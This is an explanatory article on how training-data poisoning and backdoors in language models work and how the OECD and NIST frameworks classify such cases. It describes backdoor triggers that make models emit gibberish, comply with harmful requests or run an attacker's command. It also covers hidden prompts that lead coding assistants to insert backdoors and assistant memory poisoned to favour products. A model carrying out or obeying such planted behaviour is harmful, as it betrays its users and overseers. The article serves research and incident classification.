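# Is training-data poisoning a security incident, an AI incident or both?

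## What is training-data poisoning, and why is it hard to classify?

Training-data poisoning is the deliberate adding, changing or relabelling of training examples so that a model trained on them performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. It is one kind of attack on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Many such attacks target a finished model, but a poisoner tampers earlier with the data used to train it, and other people may encounter the effects months or years later.

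*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the earliest known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models in the laboratory. Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it after less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to skew its spam filter. Somebody also submitted near-copies of a ransomware sample to VirusTotal, a threat intelligence service, which caused that ransomware family to be misclassified.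 All three systems kept learning from new data after release, which let outsiders influence their training.

### How planted examples change a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In supervised learning, developers supply examples with the right answers, called labels, such as emails marked "spam" or "legitimate". The training algorithm runs an example through the function, measures how far the output is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. It repeats this many times across the dataset. Large language models learn in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model is given the start of a passage and has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers call this long first phase pretraining. They follow it with post-training, which uses shorter rounds of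 training on selected examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

Poison enters through the average. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss on a dataset of which a fraction ε is poisoned as

L = (1 − ε) × L_clean + ε × L_poison

and the algorithm minimises the sum. Nothing in the formula marks an example as dishonest. What follows depends largely on whether the two terms pull against each other.

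Some attackers corrupt many ordinary training examples, for instance by swapping labels at random. The model cannot fit both the correct and the incorrect answers to similar inputs, so its overall performance gets worse. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. They describe an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Developers can usually spot this kind of poisoning because accuracy and other standard measures drop sharply. The size of the drop depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. In pretraining runs on language models, Halder and colleagues found that the damage to performance on clean text grew roughly as a power of that share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time.

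An attacker may instead use targeted poisoning to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, for example, to make a malware scanner pass one particular malicious file as safe. If the attacker controls the labels, a handful of mislabelled examples that resemble the target is enough. If someone else assigns the labels, the attacker has to craft correctly labelled examples that still shift the model's decision in the desired direction. This is harder, but the setting is closer to how many real pipelines work. General accuracy barely changes because the targeted inputs are such a small share of the total.

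A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, pattern or condition chosen by the attacker. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Because the trigger almost never occurs in clean data, the model can learn the poisoned examples and still fit the clean ones about as well.

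Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. An attacker slips in another 50 spam emails, about 0.5% of the training data, each containing the phrase "cobalt heron" and labelled legitimate. The company then tests the filter on 2,000 ordinary emails, none of which contains the phrase.

| | Ordinary test emails classified correctly | Spam containing the phrase that gets through |
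|---|---|---|
| Filter trained on clean data | 1,960 of 2,000 (98.0%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Filter trained on poisoned data | 1,958 of 2,000 (97.9%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |

The company sees only the left-hand column, because somebody would have to know the phrase to see the right-hand one. A gap of two emails is well within the sampling error for a test that size, around 0.3 percentage points.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) give this pattern some theoretical support. They analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly and showed that, for small amounts of poison, the change in ordinary accuracy is on the order of the square of the poisoned share, so poisoning 1% of the data changes accuracy by something like one part in ten thousand. They also showed that an attacker who uses less poison needs a stronger, and so more visible, trigger. Cutting the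 poisoned examples a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model's internal features stay fixed during training, but only about three times as strong if the model learns its own features, as modern networks do.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Until recently, most researchers expressed the amount of data an attacker must poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger training sets were harder to poison. Large models train on hundreds of billions of tokens, and an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would have to plant 260 million.

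In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported evidence against this view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on an amount of text proportional to its parameter count, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of normal text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The researchers hoped to install a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write fluently otherwise.

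The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and compared each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. An increase of 50 indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by well over 50 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The results were similar despite this more than twentyfold difference.

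Souly and colleagues found in two further settings that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In one, the backdoor switched a model's output from English to German. In the other, which used fine-tuning, a form of post-training, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, later saw the same pattern when fine-tuning models that use software tools, though in their runs no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number needed changes little as models and datasets grow, not that 250 examples are enough for every backdoor.

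The 2025 study has limits that matter for classifying such events. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and gibberish is about the mildest behaviour an attacker could choose. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds in its own account of the work that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into a training set at all, more than producing enough of it.

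Work from 2026 fills some of these gaps, though the results are mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much text planted in the comment sections of web pages would reach a training set. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the crawled pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. At these rates, an attempt would succeed on about 0.13% of crawled pages, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to land 250 documents. That is much more work than writing 250 documents, but automated posting could probably do it.

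In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents, which carry out actions on a computer. The backdoor survived post-training and made the agents run a command the attacker had chosen. With the more effective of two triggers, it fired at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts in the smallest model and on 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal the backdoor. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

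That result used poison amounting to 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents. With the weaker trigger, success fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500. They did only one training run at each level. The study shows that a dangerous backdoor can last through clean post-training, but it doesn't show whether a few hundred documents would be enough to plant one.

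Other researchers found that post-training removed more of the poisoning's effect. Graf and colleagues used planted comments to bias models towards one company over a rival, and the larger models kept less of that bias after clean instruction tuning. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor planted during fine-tuning that a later round of clean training disabled. These experiments differ in what the attacker planted and when, which may explain the disagreement. For now, knowing that someone poisoned a dataset is not enough to tell whether the released model is still affected.

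### Compromise and harm

Cybersecurity has settled terms for the three properties of systems and data that it protects from attackers: integrity, confidentiality and availability. The U.S. Code (2011) defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and NIST's glossary entry *integrity* has the same wording. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Availability means that people can reach and use it reliably and in good time.

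Poisoning primarily compromises integrity, because the attacker tampers with the training data and the trained model's parameters carry the results. It can later affect availability and confidentiality too. Poisoning can make a model useless, and so unavailable in practice, even while the server runs normally, and a backdoor can make a model reveal private data.

A security incident is roughly an event that, without authority, compromises one of these properties or imminently threatens to. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Neither definition requires what the other does, so poisoning can meet one for a long time without meeting the other.

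In the spam filter example, the attacker plants the 50 emails in March. The company retrains the filter in April, sees that it scores 97.9%, and puts it into service. In October a fraudster sends a false invoice containing "cobalt heron", the filter lets it through, and a clerk pays it. The filter's integrity was compromised by April at the latest, six months before the company lost any money. If the fraudster had never sent the invoice, the company would have lost nothing, but the filter would have been just as compromised. Someone classifying incidents in June would count this one if they went by compromise and knew about it, but not if they went by harm.

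*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study of the national-security risks, treats this dormancy as a distinct problem because an adversary can plant a manipulation well before it is useful and leave it inactive until a crisis or a specific trigger. To use a backdoor, an attacker normally has to act twice, once on the training data and once on the input, and the second act might never happen. Hu and colleagues also tried triggers made of ordinary text that can appear in a user's own request, so an innocent user, rather than the attacker, could set off the harm.

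It is not always clear whether a system has been compromised. Hershkovitz points out that a poisoner may not need to break into a protected system, because it can be enough to leave corrupted material where a future developer is likely to collect it. Someone who publishes a misleading web page has altered nothing that belongs to the developer. Tay is hard to classify for a similar reason. The change in its behaviour was public within a day, but the people responsible had used the chatbot in the ordinary way, by talking to it.

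Poisoning is also hard to classify because much of the evidence comes from experiments. Hershkovitz's list of prominent real-world cases includes both Tay and a 2018 study on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. The study showed that small changes to medical data could misdirect a model used in treatment. Both cases belong in a catalogue of what attackers can do, but there is much less reason to include the warfarin study in a record of harm to people.

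Four widely used schemes sort such cases, but they list different kinds of things. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines events and uses harm as the test for an AI incident. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the access required. ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, records attack techniques, along with case studies of attacks and demonstrations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, records events in which AI systems harmed people or nearly did. The schemes differ over poisoning partly because they cover different subjects. For example, NIST's taxonomy can include a method of attack years before anyone uses it on a system that matters.

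## When is poisoning an AI incident under the OECD definition?

In January 2023 the OECD set up an expert group to agree on what should count as an AI incident, so that reports from different countries would be comparable. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the result. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four classes of harm:

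- (a) injury or other harm to people's health
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- (d) harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition of an AI hazard is almost identical, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

Neither definition mentions attackers, intent or security. Poisoning a model is therefore not an AI incident in itself, and its classification depends on its consequences. The OECD also lets each country decide which incidents and hazards to address, so a national law based on these definitions could be narrower.

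### Applying the definition's elements

The phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" is broad enough to cover a poisoning case from beginning to end. In the spam filter example, the planting in March, the retraining in April and the fraud in October can form one series. Perset and Aranda chose the wording so that small incidents could add up to a serious one, but it works equally well for attacks with long gaps between stages. But they give no rule for counting incidents. If ten companies train on the same poisoned dataset, that could count as one incident or ten under the definition.

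An AI incident must involve an AI system, which the OECD defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. A dataset does not meet this definition. If an attacker uploads a poisoned dataset and nobody trains on it, there is no AI incident. Even calling it a hazard stretches the OECD's hazard definition, which is also based on the development, use or malfunction of an AI system.

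Poisoning fits most easily under "development", because training is part of development. Perset and Aranda accept that development can cause harm before anyone deploys the system, and give the example of training on proprietary information in breach of copyright. They also extend "use" to intentional and unintentional misuse, which arguably includes the fraudster sending an email that contains the trigger. "Malfunction" is harder to apply, because a backdoored filter behaves as it was trained to, yet from the company's point of view it has failed. This difficulty matters little, since any one of the three words is enough. The definition also doesn't depend on who was at fault, so the company's own training run can count as development that led to harm, even though an outsider corrupted the data.

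The words "directly or indirectly" matter more, because other people's decisions often come between a poisoned model and a loss. Here a fraudster had to send the invoice and a clerk had to pay it. "Indirectly" covers that chain, but the filter must still have contributed to the loss. The poisoned filter let through 95% of spam containing the phrase and the clean one let through 2%, so there is roughly a 98% chance that a clean filter would have stopped an invoice that got past the poisoned one. In real cases there is seldom a clean model for comparison, so it is hard to show that poisoning caused a particular output.

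Perset and Aranda interpret the four classes of harm broadly. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and critical infrastructure can include financial and electoral systems in countries that treat them as critical. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation come under class (c), as breaches of fundamental rights. An organisation's financial losses and damage to its reputation come under class (d), as harm to property. The clerk's payment is therefore enough to make the spam filter case an AI incident, however small the invoice. The size of the harm matters only for the separate category of serious AI incident, which requires, for example, a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

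### Is a corrupted model harmed property?

Between April and October, the company has a backdoored filter but has lost no money. Whether an AI incident has already happened depends on whether the damage to the model counts as "harm to property".

On a broad reading, damage to the model itself counts as harm. The company paid to build the filter, and the filter is now worth less than the company thinks. Perset and Aranda include organisations among those an incident can harm, treat financial harm as harm to property, and accept that harm can arise during development. If all that applies to damage to the model, the AI incident dates from April. Almost any successful poisoning of a company's model would then be an AI incident as soon as training finished, and the hazard category would have little use in such cases.

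On a narrow reading, the definition's wording requires the AI system to lead to the harm, which suggests that the harm is something other than damage to the system. Someone who cuts a car's brake lines has damaged the car, but the car has not hurt anybody until it crashes. The copyright example fits this reading because the people harmed are third parties, not the developer. A clarification that hazards can lie in elements of a system's training also fits. On this reading, the filter is a hazard from April and an incident from October.

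The narrow reading fits the wording better, but repair costs complicate it. Suppose the company finds the backdoor in July and pays to clean the data and retrain. It has now suffered a financial loss, and because the definition includes the word "indirectly", one could argue that the filter's development led to that loss. The incident would then date from the discovery. If the company had never checked its models, it would have only a hazard it didn't know about, rather than an AI incident to report. Perset and Aranda do not address this point.

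The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents uses language models to label news stories, and some of its labels favour the broad reading. The clearest example is the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026). An engineer in Beijing deleted a company's models and training data to free server space for his own use, and a court sent him to prison. The monitor labelled this an incident involving property damage because the AI system's development and use "were directly harmed". But the definition covers harm that an AI system causes, and here the system suffered the harm.

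In a second record, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), the OECD's monitor treated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as direct harm to property and organisational assets. This record gives limited support because an AI agent carried out the attack, so an AI system led to the harm on either reading.

Deletion also differs from poisoning because the owner soon notices it. An episode at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is a closer comparison. The company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for allegedly interfering with its model training (Fortune, 2024). Posts on Chinese social media said a trainee had injected code and altered parameters. If that damaged a model, it was an AI incident on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it was one only if the model, or the work of developing it, went on to cause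 further harm.

### When a poisoned model is a hazard

Perset and Aranda set no probability for "plausibly", no time limit and no list of factors to weigh. For a backdoor, it must be plausible that the model still has the backdoor after all its training, that somebody uses the model, that the trigger appears in an input, and that the resulting behaviour hurts someone. The spam filter in June easily meets these conditions because it is in service, it lets through nearly all spam containing the phrase, and the attacker presumably planted the phrase to use it.

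The 250-document study by Anthropic and its partners makes it plausible that an attacker could plant a backdoor, but provides little evidence about whether anyone would be hurt. Research on medical models comes closer to showing harm. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, a study in *Nature Medicine* found that replacing as little as 0.001% of a model's training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

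The OECD scheme also treats near misses as hazards. If the clerk had recognised the invoice as false and refused to pay, the case would have remained a hazard, whereas the AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident. A hazard exists whether or not anyone has found it, so the filter was a hazard in June even if nobody at the company suspected anything, though in that case nobody could have reported it.

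Laboratory demonstrations are harder to classify. A backdoored model that researchers train, measure and delete could not plausibly hurt anyone, but the technique they publish could. Perset and Aranda include "AI-related risks" among hazards to the extent that those risks could lead to incidents, which seems to cover the technique. Hazards would then be a very broad category that includes both a bank's compromised fraud detector and a general finding about language models, although only the bank has something to repair.

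### What the reporting framework can record

In March 2025 the OECD published a common format for reports of AI incidents and hazards. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) selected 29 criteria from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Countries can make more of the 29 mandatory.

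Several of the fields can hold details of a poisoning case. The table shows what the company in the spam filter example might enter after the fraud.

| Field | Mandatory? | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3. How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Failure to act: the filter missed a fraudulent email |
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | No | One date, though the planting, retraining and payment fell in different months |
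| 10. Severity | Yes | Incident (before the payment, hazard) |
| 11. Harm type | Yes | Economic/property |
| 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No | Yes: a fraudster exploited hidden behaviour |
| 16. AI principles | No | Robustness; digital security |
| 21. Link to training data | No | Yes: somebody added 50 mislabelled emails |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | No | Send spam containing "cobalt heron" |

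Field 3 is the only mandatory field about cause, and its options do not fit poisoning well. Perset and colleagues describe malicious use as a case in which the system may work as intended but somebody uses it to do harm, such as using facial recognition on people who haven't consented, whereas a poisoner has changed the system itself. Flawed training data appears among the options, but as a developer's error, such as a data scientist training a model on bad data. That attributes the mistake to the victim of the attack. "Failure to act" fits the spam filter best, since the framework's example is a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions, but it describes only the last step. Submitters may choose several options or write in another, so a careful submitter can still explain what happened.

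Field 21 is the natural place to report poisoning, but it is optional and consists of a checkbox and a short answer. The checkbox does not distinguish examples planted by an attacker from data that was biased or out of date, so anyone counting poisoning cases would have to read every answer. An engineer would need the trigger reported in Field 28 to check other models, but a criminal could use it to exploit the backdoor, and none of the 29 fields lets a submitter mark an answer as confidential.

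The framework has no field for the attacker, the vulnerability that let the poison in, or how widely the method of attack is known. It also has no field for which other models were trained on the same data, which is probably the most urgent question after a poisoned public dataset comes to light. A submitter could put all this in the description or under "additional information", but Perset and colleagues themselves prefer fixed options where possible because fixed options make reports easier to compare. A company could fill in all seven mandatory fields accurately without mentioning that there had been an attack.

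The choice of sources helps explain the gap. Perset and colleagues drew their 88 criteria from an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, an OECD portal on product recalls and the OECD's own monitor. None of these is mainly a catalogue of cyberattacks or software vulnerabilities. Of the 29 final criteria, ten qualified because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 were included as useful additions. There have since been proposals to add security fields.

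### How the OECD's monitor labels poisoning cases

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies the definitions to press coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles daily and groups those about the same event. One language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and each group gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and details such as harm type. The OECD does not verify the information from the press, and each record carries a notice not to report its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members. A label is therefore evidence of how a language model applied the definition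 to a news story, and much weaker evidence of what the OECD meant by it.

Eleven records dated between March 2025 and June 2026 concern data that somebody planted, manipulated or failed to clean. Six describe activity outside the laboratory, and the monitor labelled all of them as incidents. The other five describe research, and the monitor labelled three as hazards and two as incidents.

The record closest to training-data poisoning, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (April 2026), describes a covert trade in which people insert false data and backdoors into large models. The generated reason for the incident label is that these attacks "have already caused or are causing" harms such as misinformation and corrupted decision-making. It also mentions recommendations that "can cause" physical and financial harm, but it identifies no particular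 model or victim. The record was probably based on an official warning, which Global Times reported in *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026). A warning about risks would normally count as a hazard, unless the authorities also described damage that had already happened.

In March 2026 the monitor created two records, within a day of each other, about Chinese marketing firms selling generative engine optimisation, which means publishing material designed to make chatbots recommend a product. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) and its *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) both carry the incident label because the practice misled consumers. The second also relies on false advertising and unfair competition as breaches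 of legal obligations. Class (c) covers only laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, so ordinary advertising law seems to fall outside it. Consumers who paid for a worthless product would still have suffered financial harm under class (d).

The first of these two records describes the practice as poisoning training data, but that may be wrong. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that the firms mass-produced promotional articles to manipulate what AI retrieves when it answers a question. In retrieval, a chatbot looks up web pages when asked a question and adds them to its input. This does not change its parameters, and the effect can disappear when the pages are removed.

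The same doubt applies to a record on Russian propaganda. The OECD's *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* (2025) concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites with more than 3.6 million pro-Russian articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found chatbots repeating the network's false claims. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The monitor's summary also overstates the finding. It puts the share of chatbot outputs reflecting false narratives at about 33%, whereas the generated reason correctly limits that figure to the cases NewsGuard tested.

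A later campaign did target training data. In the OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), a Kremlin-linked agency created thousands of fake sites and copies of Wikipedia to influence search engines and poison AI training data. The monitor found harm to communities because misinformation was spreading and AI systems were training on biased data. AI systems did not cause the spread of misinformation from the sites themselves, so the incident label depends on evidence that search engines or chatbots passed it on. In its reasons for both Russian records, the monitor puts disinformation under harm to communities, in class (d). Perset and Aranda place it in class (c), but this difference does not change the label.

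Some records treat attempts as harm. Microsoft found more than 50 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons and links. The instructions altered the stored memory of users' AI assistants, rather than training data, so that the assistants would favour certain products. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) includes a generated explanation that the harm was real because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts. Attempts show that a threat exists, but not that anyone received bad advice or acted on it.

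The clearest hazard among the research records is the OECD's *AI Models Can Subliminally Transmit Biases and Unsafe Behaviors During Training* (2026). Researchers found that one model could pass unsafe behaviour to another through synthetic training data, even after they had removed explicit references to it. The monitor lists this as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Uncovers and Controls Harmful 'Personas' in AI Models* (2025), which covers harmful behaviour that arises from bad training data, is listed as a hazard for the same reason.

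In September 2025, security researchers showed that attackers could get AI coding assistants to insert backdoors into software by hiding malicious prompts in outside sources that the assistants read. The OECD's *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* labels this an incident. In the generated reason for the label, demonstrated exploits count "even if simulated", as does harm that is "realized or imminent". But the 2024 definition has no category of imminent harm, and harm that has not yet happened makes an event a hazard, however close the harm is. Four of the five articles in the group were labelled incidents. The fifth, from the trade publication SC Media, was labelled a hazard because it reported no direct harm, which fits the definition better. Two months later, the monitor's reasoning for another simulation was similarly strict. The OECD's *Microsoft's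 AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes the weaknesses as ones that could plausibly lead to incidents.

The incident label is easier to defend for the other experiment. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot then presented the disease as real, as the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) recounts. These chatbots were public and the false information reached users, so the experiment had effects outside the laboratory. Even so, the generated reason for the label mentions only potential harms, such as anxiety or inappropriate treatment, and gives no example of a person who was harmed.

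The remaining record, the OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025), concerns adult, gambling and spam content in the Chinese text that models such as GPT-4o learned from. This is pollution and not an attack, but it raises the same question about harm. The record also happens to test the monitor's method, because four outlets ran an article under essentially the same headline. The monitor labelled three of the copies hazards and the fourth an incident. It described the misinformation and poor user experience as "realized harm" in the fourth but only as a risk in the others. The reason displayed at the top of the record comes from a fifth article, in the Epoch Times, about how AI is changing the way people speak.

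The OECD also uses these labels in its own research. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Press coverage can support this kind of study even when individual labels are unreliable. Counting poisoning incidents from the same records would be much riskier, because most of the six real-world cases either involved retrieved pages or stored memory, or left it unclear whether any model learned from the planted material.

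## How does NIST's attack taxonomy sort poisoning and backdoors?

Some of the OECD monitor's records use "poisoning" both for planted training data and for web pages that a chatbot looks up. NIST's taxonomy separates the two because it sorts attacks by how they work rather than by what they lead to. Vassilev and colleagues published the current final edition, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, in March 2025 to give machine-learning researchers and security staff a common vocabulary. Using it is voluntary. It covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, so it excludes breaking into the server that hosts a model, an ordinary cyberattack that other taxonomies cover. It also excludes models that are inaccurate because of bad design, since nobody attacked them.

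### The five dimensions

The taxonomy has five dimensions. The first is the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a category or number to its input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces new content such as text or images. The second is the stage of learning at which the attacker acts, training or deployment. Poisoning by definition happens during training.

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker's goal by the system property the attacker wants to violate. The goal can be availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise. For generative systems, they add misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

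Capabilities are the things an attacker can change or access: the training data, the model's parameters, the finished model's inputs ("testing data control"), the source code, or only the model's answers to the attacker's queries. The list also includes a restriction, "label limit", for attackers who cannot choose the labels on their examples, whose attacks are called clean-label. For generative systems, NIST adds resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that a model reads while answering.

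The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between, perhaps knowing the model's design but not its parameters.

The attacker goals in NIST's taxonomy only partly match the three security properties. "Privacy" covers roughly what cybersecurity calls confidentiality. "Integrity violation" means forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and give the outputs the attacker wants, whereas the U.S. Code's definition of integrity concerns improper changes to information. Scrambling labels to ruin a spam filter improperly changes information, but in NIST's terms it is an availability attack. A company whose case falls under "availability" may therefore still have altered data.

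### The classes of poisoning

The 2025 edition has an index that gives each kind of attack an identifier. The main classes for predictive AI are as follows.

| Class | What the attacker controls | What changes in the model | Property violated, in NIST's terms | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | Accuracy falls on inputs of every kind | Availability | NISTAML.013 |
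| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | A few chosen inputs get the wrong answer | Integrity | NISTAML.024 |
| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later the input | The model links a trigger to the attacker's chosen output | Integrity | NISTAML.023 |
| Model poisoning | The parameters, or updates to them | General damage, targeted errors or a backdoor | Availability or integrity | NISTAML.011 or NISTAML.026 |

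Clean-label poisoning has the identifier NISTAML.012, which appears under both availability and integrity, and clean-label backdoors have NISTAML.021. Attackers have to use the clean-label variant when they don't control the labels, for example when they submit files to a malware-sharing service and antivirus tools assign the labels. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors.

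The simplest availability attack, flipping labels, may require poisoning a large share of the data. An attacker can poison less by calculating which examples would do the most damage, but this may require white-box access. An attacker with only partial knowledge usually builds a substitute model, designs the poisoned examples against it, and relies on them to transfer to the target.

The line between availability and integrity is sometimes blurry. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants often retrains on readings from the plant, so an attacker can feed it readings that imitate a corrupted sensor until it accepts them as normal. Vassilev and colleagues discuss this under availability poisoning, but the detector then misses the attacks the attacker wants it to miss, which fits their description of an integrity violation at least as well.

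Targeted poisoning can also affect a whole subpopulation rather than single inputs, such as all records that share certain features. The attacker then needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group.

Backdoor attacks are the only class in the literature that requires the attacker to control both training data and later inputs. The trigger can be a word or a patch, but researchers have also used sunglasses and earrings to set off backdoors in face recognition. Someone who controls the training code can also install a backdoor, and an "architectural" backdoor is a malicious change to the model's structure. Neither route is training-data poisoning, even though the resulting model may behave the same way.

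The same is true of model poisoning. Most of the research on it concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. A compromised participant can send malicious updates. An attacker usually has to control a large percentage of the participants to degrade the shared model this way, and a backdoor tends to fade if the compromised participants stop taking part regularly. The sabotage alleged at ByteDance would belong under model poisoning or source code control.

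### Generative models and the supply chain

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, because developers depend on data and models that other people supply. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace what they host. Poison can also enter in post-training, when developers collect examples or ratings from large numbers of people. One possible result is a backdoor that works as a universal jailbreak, in which a word or phrase makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In model poisoning, the attacker offers developers a ready-made model that already contains the backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive fine-tuning and extra safety training.

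The index departs slightly from this arrangement. It lists only model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, while data poisoning appears under availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy. A universal jailbreak serves misuse, and the document's diagram of generative attacks shows data and backdoor poisoning in that category, but the index lists only prompt injection there. Two careful people could therefore classify the same poisoned model differently. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document by Vassilev and colleagues has noted an error on the first page of the index, which NIST plans to correct in a future revision.

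The taxonomy is clearer on retrieved material. It classifies planting false documents in the collection that a chatbot searches, which researchers call knowledge base poisoning, as indirect prompt injection. The attacker has resource control, acts at deployment and does not change the model's parameters. The Chinese marketing firms that published articles for chatbots to retrieve would fall into this class, as would the Pravda network to the extent that chatbots were looking up its pages. The same articles would also be data poisoning if someone had planted them for use in training and a developer later trained on them.

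### What changed from the 2023 edition, and what may change next

NIST published the previous edition, by Vassilev and colleagues and dated 2023, in January 2024. According to NIST, the new edition updated and restructured the section on generative AI. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev lists supply-chain attacks, AI agents and the main classes of prompt injection among the generative AI updates. He also points to the index, which lets people refer to an exact kind of attack, and expects companies to use it in building products that check compliance. The index is probably the most useful addition for poisoning, since an engineer can write "NISTAML.023" in a report and a reader can look up the attack.

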